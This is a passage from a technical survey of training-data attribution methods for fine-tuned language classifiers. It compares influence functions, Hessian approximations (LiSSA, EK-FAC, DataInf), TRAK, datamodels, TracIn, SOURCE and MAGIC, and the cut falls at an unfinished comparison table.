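The derivation requires that a best set of parameters exists, that it is unique, and that training reaches it. Fine-tuned classifiers meet none of these conditions.

If a classifier labels every training example correctly, doubling the weights of its classification head raises every margin and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. Without a penalty on large weights, the loss has no minimum. Many different parameter settings also fit the data equally well, because 50,000 labelled pairs are too few to determine 110 million parameters. And training usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the gradient reaches zero.

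A training run can reach many good solutions, and which one it reaches depends on where it started. In fine-tuning, the starting point is the pretrained weights and the random classification head, and the influence formula includes neither. Bae and colleagues add that the formula omits the optimiser and when an example appeared in training. Their method, SOURCE, uses checkpoints to address this. If a model is trained in two stages, computing influence over the combined data would assume that the final parameters are optimal for both stages, although the second may have undone part of the first. This problem is less severe when the scores cover only the fine-tuning examples.

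In practice, people use the final parameters in place of $\theta^\star$, with no guarantee that this is valid. Wei and colleagues show that it has some justification if the aim is to predict the effect of training the finished model a little further. Their derivation doesn't assume an optimum, and it produces an extra term that depends on how far the parameters would move if training continued on all the data. Existing methods omit this term, in effect treating the model as converged.

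### Damping

A flat direction, with a curvature of zero, makes the Hessian impossible to invert. Damping solves this by adding a positive constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-parameter model it has the following effect:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
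| 10 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Damping barely changes A's score until $\lambda$ is comparable to the steep curvature of 10, but it cuts B's score by a factor of eleven at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=100$, A's score is about 1.8 times B's, close to the 2 to 1 ratio of the dot products. The damping constant therefore determines whether the scores are closer to those of the undamped influence function or the gradient dot product, so two papers that both report "influence functions" may be testing rather different scores.

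Damping can also be interpreted as a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ during fine-tuning. Adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the training loss would change its Hessian from $H$ to $H+\lambda I$. Most fine-tuning recipes have no such penalty, but stopping early also keeps the parameters near their starting point, especially along flat directions. Some damping is therefore probably more realistic than none, though the right amount still has to be found by trial. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 in their iterative methods because it approximated further training better than the 0.001 used in earlier work.

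Adding $\lambda$ doesn't help if the curvature is strongly negative, as it can be when training hasn't reached a minimum. Most methods therefore first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Write $g_i = \nabla f(z_i;\theta)$ for the gradient of a training example's margin. Differentiating $L=\log(1+e^{-f})$ twice gives

$$H = \frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^\top \;-\; \frac1n\sum_i (1-p_i)\,\nabla^2 f(z_i;\theta).$$

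The Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the first sum alone. It can't have negative curvature because it is a sum of squares. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes replacing the Hessian with $G$ as standard practice. For the usual classification losses, $G$ equals the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to its parameters.

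*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discarded sum is small when a model fits its training data closely, because $1-p_i$ is then near zero, or when its output is nearly linear in its parameters. Many fine-tuned classifiers meet the first condition. When neither condition holds, the discarded sum may contain useful information about curvature.

### Inverting a matrix too large to store

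For BERT, $G$ has about 12 quadrillion entries, so no one computes it or its inverse in full. The influence score requires only the product of the inverse with a single vector, and several methods approximate that product.

LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used in 2017, starts from the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \cdots$, which also works for matrices. With $v$ as the query's gradient, it repeats the update

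$$u \leftarrow u - \alpha\,(G+\lambda I)\,u + \alpha v$$

until $u$ stops changing, at which point $(G+\lambda I)u = v$ and $u$ is the product it set out to find. Here $\alpha$ is a step size. Multiplying $G$ by a vector takes only a couple of passes through the network, and a random batch of training examples serves as a stand-in for the full set. The last step is to take the dot product of $u$ with each training gradient.

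LiSSA progresses very slowly along flat directions because $\alpha$ must be small enough for the steepest one. In the two-parameter model without damping, $\alpha$ must stay below 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.09$ and a start from zero, the steep direction is 99% finished after two steps, but the flat one is only 60% finished after 100 and needs about 500 to reach 99%. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ steps acts roughly like extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$. A poor result from LiSSA may therefore reflect an unfinished calculation rather than a weakness of influence functions. Each new query also needs its own series of updates.

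The Arnoldi method, one of the baselines in the TRAK paper, does most of its computation once and reuses it for every query. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian and uses the results to find the directions with the largest curvature. It then projects every gradient onto those few directions, where inverting the Hessian means dividing by one number per direction. In the two-parameter model, keeping only the direction with the largest curvature would give A its correct score of 0.2 but give B a score of zero, although B's true influence is 10.

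That loss can matter in real networks. Wang and colleagues computed influence scores for small image classifiers using only directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied. The LDS fell when they used only the high-curvature directions, and it kept rising as their solver made progress on the flatter ones. They did not repeat this experiment on a language model.

EK-FAC keeps all directions and gains its speed by assuming a simple structure. It first treats each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that links parameters in different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one input vector $a$ is the product $s a^\top$, where $s$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The layer's block of $G$ is then an average of $(aa^\top)\otimes(ss^\top)$, where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The older K-FAC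 approximation replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages,

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A\otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top].$$

The approximation $A\otimes S$ would be exact if $a$ and $s$ were independent. An attention matrix in BERT has 768 × 768 weights, so its full block would contain 348 billion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 1.2 million. Inverting $A\otimes S$ requires inverting only the two small matrices.

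Independence is a crude assumption, because inputs that strongly activate a layer may also be those on which the model makes large errors. EK-FAC partly corrects for this. It keeps the principal directions $u_k$ of $A\otimes S$ but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average of $(u_k^\top g)^2$ over the layer's gradients $g$. Hong and colleagues found that this correction removes the largest source of error in K-FAC, and that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better attributions. They used small fully connected networks and 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, so how well the second finding holds for transformers is an open question.

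EK-FAC corrects the curvature values but not the directions along which they are measured. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) bounds EK-FAC's error using only how well its curvature values match the true ones, but the proof assumes that the directions are correct. If they were, the measured values would also be correct, apart from sampling error, so the bound leaves out error in the directions, which is the main remaining problem.

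LiSSA approaches the exact answer if it runs long enough, but more computation does not reduce EK-FAC's error. Wang and colleagues combine the two in ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to rescale each LiSSA update so that flat and steep directions converge at similar speeds. Starting from zero, ASTRA's first step reproduces the EK-FAC answer, and later steps improve on it.

### DataInf and low-rank adapters

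DataInf is an approximation that needs less computation and is designed for models tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W+BA$ (this $A$ is unrelated to the one in K-FAC). If $W$ is $m\times p$, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times p$, with a small $r$ such as 8. For one of BERT's attention matrices, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Influence calculations need gradients only for the trained numbers, so LoRA reduces the computation required by every method.

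According to Wei and colleagues, DataInf also treats layers separately, and it uses the average of $v_iv_i^\top$ as the curvature, where $v_i$ is the layer's part of the loss gradient $\nabla L(z_i)$. It then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\ \frac1n\sum_i\big(v_iv_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{v_iv_i^\top}{\lambda+\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\Big).$$

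The right-hand side needs no matrix inversion, only dot products between gradients. But the inverse of an average can be very different from the average of the inverses. For example, the inverse of the average of 1 and 9 is 0.2, while the average of their inverses is about 0.56.

The formula suggests that the swap preserves little information about curvature when many directions matter. The exact inverse is $\frac1\lambda(I-K)$, where $K$ has an eigenvalue close to 1 for every direction whose curvature is well above $\lambda$. If a layer has 500 such directions, the eigenvalues of $K$ add up to nearly 500 or more. In DataInf, the eigenvalues of the matrix that replaces $K$ add up to at most 1. That matrix can largely cancel one direction or slightly weaken many, so the result is close to $I/\lambda$, which gives the ordinary dot product.

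Wei and colleagues' experiments support this: the cosine similarity between DataInf's scores and Grad-Dot's was typically above 0.95 on tabular, image and text models. Their text model was a fully fine-tuned BERT rather than a LoRA model, but the limit of 1 also applies to adapter matrices. With heavy damping, the exact influence function also approaches the dot product, so the swap does little harm.

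### TRAK

TRAK reaches a similar formula by treating the fine-tuned network as a logistic regression. Park and colleagues present it as five steps.

The first is to linearise the margin around the final parameters:

$$\hat f(z;\theta) = f(z;\theta^\star)+\nabla f(z;\theta^\star)^\top(\theta-\theta^\star).$$

Because the training loss is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, replacing $f$ with $\hat f$ turns training into logistic regression. Each example's input is now its gradient $g_i$ instead of its text, and the terms that don't depend on $\theta$ become a fixed offset.

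A logistic regression with 110 million inputs per example is still impractical, so the second step shrinks the gradients. TRAK multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix $\mathbf{P}$, with entries drawn from a normal distribution, to get a vector of only $k$ numbers, $\phi(z)=\mathbf{P}^\top\nabla f(z;\theta^\star)$. Such random projections approximately preserve dot products, up to a common scale factor.

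The third step applies the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression. Starting from the optimum on the full data, remove one example, fit a quadratic curve to the remaining loss, and jump to its minimum. For inputs $x_i$ stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, the estimated effect of including example $i$ on the output for an input $x$ is

$$\frac{x^\top(X^\top R X)^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i},$$

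where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The denominator accounts for the curvature that disappears along with the example. Park and colleagues found that the denominator and $R$ made little difference in practice and dropped both. Substituting the projected gradients then gives TRAK's score for a single model:

$$\tau(z,S)=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top \mathbf{Q}.$$

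- $\phi(z)$ is the projected gradient of the query's margin, a column of $k$ numbers.
- $\Phi$ is the $n\times k$ matrix whose $i$-th row is the projected gradient of training example $z_i$.
- $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a $k\times k$ matrix that plays the part of the Hessian.
- $\mathbf{Q}$ is an $n\times n$ diagonal matrix with entries $1-p_i$.

The result is a row of $n$ scores, one for each training example. The $i$-th score is $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$. The factor $1-p_i$ is 0.01 for an example that the model labels correctly with 99% confidence, and 0.95 for a mislabelled example whose given label gets a probability of 5%.

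TRAK's formula also follows from the influence function. Replacing $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\nabla L(z_i)$ with $-(1-p_i)g_i$ gives an estimated leave-one-out effect of $g(z)^\top\big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)g_jg_j^\top\big)^{-1}g_i(1-p_i)$, where $g(z)$ is the gradient of the query's margin and the two minus signs have cancelled. Projecting the gradients and dropping the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ then gives TRAK's formula. A single-model TRAK score is an undamped Gauss-Newton influence function on compressed gradients, and without a sign change, a positive score predicts that including $z_i$ in training raises the query's margin.

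The fourth step deals with random seeds. TRAK trains $M$ models on random halves of the data, computes $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$ and $\mathbf{Q}$ for each, averages each part across the models, and multiplies the two averages. Each model provides gradients and probabilities for all $n$ examples, including the half it never trained on. This probably also helps because a model that has memorised an example gives it a value of $1-p_i$ near zero, whereas models that never trained on it give a more informative value. Wei and colleagues assume access to only one finished model, so they have to use $M=1$ and lose these benefits.

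In the last step, soft-thresholding, TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any score that would cross zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores 3, 1, −2, 0.5, −1 and 2 become 2.5, 0.5, −1.5, 0, −0.5 and 1.5. The idea is that only a few training examples matter for any one query, so small scores are mostly noise. Park and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on the models they trained for TRAK. This tunes TRAK to the same measure they use to compare it with other methods.

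### What the random projection does to the inverse

Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances and dot products. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that the score also depends on the inverse of the curvature matrix, which the lemma does not cover. They prove that without damping, projection preserves all the scores only if the projection dimension $k$ is at least the rank of that matrix, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. For a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually about $n$, the number of examples. With 50,000 QNLI pairs, $k$ would have to be around 50,000.

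But exact preservation may not be desirable. If the gradients of all the training examples are linearly independent, the undamped formula gives each example no influence on any other training example, because a linear model with that much freedom can fit every example separately. Compressing the gradients makes examples share directions, and may act as a crude form of damping. This would help explain why Park and colleagues found that a larger $k$ does not always give better scores.

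With explicit damping, the requirement is much weaker. Hu and colleagues show that $k$ then needs to grow only with the effective dimension,

$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda},$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the curvature in direction $j$. This counts the directions with curvature well above $\lambda$ as nearly one each and the flatter ones as nearly nothing. In their experiments, a $k$ of 10 to 100 times $d_\lambda$ was enough to approach the best LDS available. They also found that the damping with the smallest projection error was not the one with the best LDS. Strong damping makes the formula easy to compress, but partly by removing the information about curvature that made it useful. These tests used image models with 5,000 training examples and no language models.

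### Is fine-tuning close enough to linear?

TRAK relies on its linear approximation of the margin staying accurate when the training data change. The argument for this assumption comes from the theory of very wide networks, whose gradients hardly change during training. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) traces work that extends the idea to fine-tuning, where it seems more plausible than in training from scratch because the parameters start near a good solution.

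Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, note that earlier studies mostly assumed this closeness without measuring it. They cite evidence that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, and propose enforcing linearity with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. For squared loss, they prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linearised version. The bound grows with training time and depends on how quickly the gradients change near the pretrained weights.

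They then measured the gap for RoBERTa, tuned with LoRA on two GLUE tasks. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.21 without the penalty and 0.14 with $\lambda=10$, with almost the same accuracy. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without the penalty. If that is an average per example, it is about as large as the divergence between a prediction of 96% and one of 50%. Mild penalties slightly widened the gap, and even $\lambda=10$ only reduced it to 0.43. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues read their results as support for linearisation, but judging by the SST-2 figures, ordinary fine-tuning can end up far from the linear model.

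These measurements don't establish whether TRAK's linear approximation is accurate, because they linearise around the pretrained weights and TRAK linearises around the final ones. TRAK's approximation is exact at the final weights by construction, but it holds for a model fine-tuned on different data only if the gradients are roughly the same in both models. The random classification head makes this less likely, because the gradients of all the layers beneath it depend on its values, which change with the seed.

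*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error at each step. It compares TRAK's estimates with true leave-one-out effects in two extreme cases, when the query is the training example itself and when the two are unrelated. The linearisation error is of the same order of magnitude as the effect TRAK estimates. The Newton formula adds very little error. Projection shrinks the scores unevenly. If $d$ is the number of parameters, an example's estimated influence on itself falls by a factor of about $k/d$, but its influence on an unrelated query falls only by about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

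Even so, strongly and weakly influential examples can remain far apart. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of self-influences by the 95th percentile of influences on unrelated queries. The ratio was 1.66 for the true effects and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 1.11 when they projected to half the original dimensions and to 0.42 at a tenth, where the two groups overlapped heavily. They conclude that TRAK can identify the most influential examples but does not preserve the exact ranking.

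This may be enough for a good LDS. If the effects of individual examples add up, the Pearson correlation between summed scores and summed effects over random subsets of equal size equals the correlation between individual scores and individual effects. A few examples with large effects can dominate that correlation, so ranking the many weak examples in the wrong order may lower it only slightly, provided their scores stay small.

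The theory is harder to apply to BERT because the main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples, and fine-tuned BERT has about two thousand times more parameters than examples. Projecting its 110 million parameters to 10,000 dimensions makes $k/d$ less than 1/10,000, a thousand times smaller than the ratio at which the groups overlapped in the simulation. But with so few examples, the training gradients span only a small part of the parameter space, so comparing $k$ with the total number of parameters is probably too pessimistic. The effective dimension of Hu and colleagues is likely to be a better guide.

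## How do methods use checkpoints or many retrained models?

Some attribution methods use more than the model's final parameters. Retraining methods fine-tune many models on different subsets of the data and fit scores to the results. Trajectory methods follow a single training run and estimate how each update affected the final parameters.

### Scores fitted to retrained models

Empirical influence compares the average output of models that trained on an example with the average output of models that did not. Fine-tune $M$ models on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$, and let $M_i$ be the number of subsets that contain $z_i$. The score is

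$$\tau_{\mathrm{EI}}(z)_i = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j:\,z_i\in S_j} f\big(z;\theta(S_j)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{M-M_i}\sum_{j:\,z_i\notin S_j} f\big(z;\theta(S_j)\big).$$

Bae and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their scores have the opposite sign. The same $M$ models work for every training example and query, whereas leave-one-out retraining needs new models for each example. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a version that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used in 2020 to study memorisation in image classifiers. Using random halves of the training data makes the two groups of models equally large, which gives the most precise comparison. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect, but leave fewer models trained without the example.

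The five invented subsets used earlier to illustrate the linear datamodeling score also show the weakness of this estimate. The three subsets containing example 1 have an average margin of 1.53, and the other two average 0.75, so example 1 scores the difference, 0.78. But two of the three subsets with example 1 also contain example 6, which has the highest score, 0.95, so some of example 1's score may be due to example 6.

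More runs reduce such coincidences, but slowly. If the effects of individual examples add up, the correlation between the estimated scores and the true effects is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n(1+r)/M}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $r$ is the noise-to-signal ratio. With 50,000 QNLI pairs and the ratio of 0.19 that Vary and colleagues estimated, 500 runs give a correlation of about 0.09 and 20,000 runs give 0.50. Reaching 0.9 would take about 250,000. Bae and colleagues tried the method with 512 small networks trained on halves of about 6,000 FashionMNIST clothing images. Its LDS was 0.11, and the formula suggests that even without seed noise it could not have exceeded about 0.28.

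Datamodels estimate all the weights together, so the regression can separate example 1 from example 6 once enough subsets contain only one of them. For each query, Ilyas and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\Big(\theta_0+\sum_{i:\,z_i\in S_j}\theta_i-f\big(z;\theta(S_j)\big)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|\theta_i| .$$

The first term measures how badly the weights predict the retrained models' outputs. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of each weight and pushes many of them to exactly zero, on the assumption that few examples matter for any one query. Ilyas and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each query, using models they held out from the fit.

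The penalty is essential when there are fewer runs than training examples, because without it infinitely many sets of weights would fit the outputs perfectly. It also helps when there are many runs. On CIFAR-10, a regression without the penalty on 300,000 networks predicted new outputs less accurately than a regression with the best $\lambda$ on 10,000 networks.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that empirical influence and unpenalised regression give the same scores, up to a scale factor, with unlimited training runs on random halves of the training data. When runs are limited, the two methods differ in how well they use them. In the group's image experiments, empirical influence predicted model outputs worse than regression-based datamodels on every measure. Regression is only one possible reason, because the two methods also differed in the number of models and in whether they used correctness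 or the margin.

### An oracle with a limited budget

Park and colleagues call datamodels an oracle because the regression optimises almost exactly what the LDS measures. It picks the scores whose sums best match the outputs of models retrained on random subsets. With unlimited runs and no regularisation penalty, these scores would have the lowest possible squared error, and their rank correlation would normally be close to the highest possible.

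Real datamodels fall short of that ceiling. Park and colleagues estimated 50,000 weights from 20,000 QNLI runs, and they say that accurate estimates may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs. The penalty partly makes up for the shortage of runs by discarding weak effects, but thousands of weak effects can together change the output of a model trained on a random half of the data. Another method could therefore outscore a datamodel fitted to too few runs.

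The ceiling also depends on the subset ratio $\alpha$. In the earlier example, either of two duplicate training pairs raises the margin from 0 to 2, so including one copy helps only if the other is absent. The average effect of including a copy is $2(1-\alpha)$, which is 1 for random halves but only 0.2 when each subset keeps 90% of the data. Ilyas and colleagues find a similar pattern with photographs, where smaller subsets reveal the influence of large groups of similar images, while larger subsets isolate the few images that an unusual query depends on. A datamodel fitted to random halves is therefore not a reliable ground truth for the effects of small deletions.

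### TracIn

TracIn, short for "tracing gradient descent influence", avoids retraining by tracking how each update changes the query's loss. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) first defines influence for an idealised run that uses one example per step. The influence of $z_i$ is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that use $z_i$. The influences of all training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over the whole run.

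This ideal version requires knowing the queries before training starts, and it has no obvious way to divide the change among the examples in a batch. The practical version replaces each change with its first-order estimate, the product of two gradients and the learning rate, and evaluates it only at $C$ saved checkpoints:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{TracIn}}(z)_i=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}\eta_c\,\nabla f(z;\theta_c)^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta_c).$$

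Here $\theta_c$ are the parameters at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate there. Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that the example raises $f$. The formula assumes that, between checkpoints, training uses each example once and the learning rate is constant.

On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimates and the actual changes in loss at each step. The choice of checkpoints mattered more than the error from this approximation. A single checkpoint from mid-training matched the full step-by-step calculation better than the final checkpoint did, because most gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

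The main objection to TracIn is that it ignores curvature, which determines how later steps change the effect of an earlier one. In the two-parameter model used to explain influence functions, example A moves the parameters in a direction with curvature 10, and example B moves them in a direction with curvature 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.05, each later step halves A's displacement but removes only 0.5% of B's. After 20 more steps, about a millionth of A's effect remains, compared with 90% of B's, but TracIn would still score A twice as high as B.

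Garima and colleagues defend their definition by pointing to duplicate examples, which can each have a leave-one-out effect of zero. They consider an account of what happened during training more informative. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, write that TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the parameters over time, while the other methods they survey estimate what would happen if the training set changed. The LDS tests how well a method predicts the effects of changing the training set, so a low score doesn't show that TracIn fails to describe what happened during training.

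### Following one change to the end of training

Unrolled differentiation also adds up contributions from individual steps, but it carries each one through the rest of the run. Take stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with batches of $B$ examples, and give one training example $z_i$ the weight $1+\epsilon$. Each update becomes

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{z_j\in \mathcal B_k}\big(1+\epsilon\,[z_j=z_i]\big)\nabla L(z_j;\theta_k),$$

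where $\mathcal B_k$ is the batch at step $k$ and the bracket equals 1 for $z_i$ and 0 for every other example. As before, $\epsilon=0$ is the original run and $\epsilon=-1$ removes the example.

Increasing $\epsilon$ slightly has a direct effect at every step whose batch contains $z_i$. It moves the parameters by $-\frac{\eta_k}{B}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. To see what happens next, suppose that a small vector $u$ displaces the parameters before some later step $k$. The batch gradient then changes by about $H_ku$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of that batch's loss, and after the update the displacement is

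$$u-\eta_kH_ku=J_ku,\qquad J_k=I-\eta_kH_k .$$

Each later step multiplies the displacement by its own $J_k$. Adding up the direct effects, each carried to the final step $T$, and projecting the total onto the query's gradient gives

$$\tau_{\mathrm{UD}}(z)_i=-\sum_{k:\,z_i\in\mathcal B_k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\nabla f(z;\theta_T)^\top J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta_k).$$

The fast version of a method called Hydra replaces every $J_k$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a sum of gradient products much like TracIn's. On FashionMNIST, Bae and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.16 for Hydra with a single model, against 0.30 for influence functions, which include curvature but only at the end of training. They conclude that an accurate Hessian matters.

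The formula never requires a full Hessian. The computation starts with the query's gradient at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps, multiplying this vector by one $J_k$ at a time and taking its dot product with the gradients of the examples in each batch. A single pass through the steps scores the whole training set for one query.

$H_k$ and the training gradients at step $k$ both depend on $\theta_k$, so the backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Training for three passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 4,700 steps. BERT's parameters occupy 0.44 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, so saving them at every step would take about two terabytes. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning BERT, also keeps two running averages for each parameter, and saving those too would bring the total to about six terabytes. In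 2024, the largest exactly unrolled model that Bae and colleagues knew of had 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE

SOURCE replaces the thousands of intermediate states with a few checkpoints. Bae and colleagues divide training into segments and assume that each training example's average gradient $\bar g_i$, the average Hessian $\bar H$ and the learning rate $\bar\eta$ stay constant within each segment. They also treat the random variation at different steps as independent. They estimate the average effect over random batch orders, so they don't need to know when the run used each example.

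In a segment of $K$ steps, an average batch contains $z_i$ with probability $B/n$. Its expected direct effect at each step is therefore $-\bar\eta\bar g_i/n$, and each later step in the segment multiplies that by $I-\bar\eta\bar H$. The contributions form a geometric series:

$$\frac{\bar\eta}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1}(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^s\,\bar g_i=\frac1n\Big(I-(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K\Big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g_i\approx\frac1n\Big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\Big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g_i .$$

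Call the right-hand side, without the factor $1/n$, $\bar r_i$. The next segment multiplies it by its own $\bar S=e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$, which nearly erases displacements in steep directions and preserves them in flat ones. With $L$ segments, the score is

$$\tau_{\mathrm{SOURCE}}(z)_i=-\nabla f(z;\theta_T)^\top\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_{\ell,i}.$$

With a single segment, the formula has no $\bar S$ factors and closely resembles a damped influence function. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$, while a damped influence function multiplies it by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. The two multipliers are similar if $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$, as in the following values for $\bar\eta K=10$.

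| Curvature $\sigma$ | No damping | SOURCE, one segment | Damped, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

SOURCE thus uses less damping (a smaller $\lambda$) for longer training runs. In principle, this removes the need to choose $\lambda$ by trial and error, since $\bar\eta$ and $K$ are known.

Adam complicates this for BERT because it scales each parameter's step separately. Bae and colleagues represent the scaling by a matrix $P$, and the damping term becomes $\lambda P^{-1}$ instead of $\lambda I$, so parameters that take larger steps get less damping. The exact formula is hard to combine with EK-FAC, which they use for the Hessian, so they compute the exponential with a cruder approximation that ignores interactions between parameters. Their experiments generally used six checkpoints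 in three segments.

The assumption of constant gradients is probably least accurate at the start of fine-tuning, when the classification head is still random and the gradients of the layers below it change quickly. Using more segments would help but would require processing more checkpoints.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) returns to exact differentiation and solves the storage problem by recomputing states instead of saving them all. It scores example $i$ by the derivative of the final output with respect to the example's weight $w_i$, evaluated at the full training set.

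The REPLAY algorithm computes this derivative. It keeps only about $\log T$ of the $T$ training states at a time, and reruns short stretches of training to recover the others as the backward pass reaches them. Each state includes Adam's running averages as well as the parameters, because changing one example's weight alters the averages and, through them, every later step. The calculation doesn't approximate the Hessian or assume that training converged. The only approximation is the linear extrapolation from the full dataset to a smaller one, and Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions got worse as they removed more data, from 1% up to 20%. They did not test removing a random half of the data, which is common in other work.

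The method requires deterministic training. The initial head, the order of the examples and any dropout must be identical each time the run is repeated, because recomputed states have to match the originals and the derivative describes one particular run. Ilyas and Engstrom use the term single-model attribution for predicting how a specific model would have turned out on different data with the same seed. Because the seed is fixed, none of the variation in outputs is unpredictable noise. Removing an example also leaves a gap in its batch instead of reshuffling the rest, so the comparison differs slightly from fine-tuning afresh on a smaller dataset.

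The training procedure must be smooth as well as deterministic, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom report that a few hundred steps of preliminary training are enough to make a run smooth, which suggests that smoothness is easier to achieve when fine-tuning from pretrained weights. Small settings can still matter. In *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library with a deterministic trainer, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe the constant that Adam adds under a square root as sensitive. The likely reason is that the slope of a square root becomes infinite at zero.

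In *MathaMAGICal* (2026), Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested MAGIC on a longer run, in which an 86-million-parameter language model learned arithmetic from scratch. The backward gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, and 45% of the scores had overflowed the computer's number range after 30,518 steps. Such growth is possible because $I-\eta H$ magnifies displacements in directions of negative curvature. Clipping the gradient removed the overflow, but the LDS was only about 0.2, no better than chance with the 12 subsets tested. On a larger model, scores for 100-step stretches predicted retraining well. A BERT fine-tuning run of a few thousand steps falls between these two lengths, though it starts from a much better solution.

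Someone who wants the average effect over seeds can run MAGIC on several seeds and average the scores. The less the runs agree, the more seeds this takes. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of individual blocks of text had correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 between runs. If 0.09 also held for fine-tuning, and each run's scores were a shared effect plus independent variation, scores from one run would have a correlation of only 0.3 with the average effect, and averaging ten runs would raise it to about 0.7. Scores that predict one model's behaviour almost perfectly can therefore be of little use for predicting the behaviour of another model trained on the same data.

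MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through training for each query. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use fewer passes by running them on weighted combinations of queries and estimating the individual scores from the results. This works because differentiation is linear, so a combination of queries gives the same combination of their scores.

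### What a short fine-tuning run requires

The methods differ in how much of the training procedure their scores reflect.

| Method | Optimiser | Early stopping | Several training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
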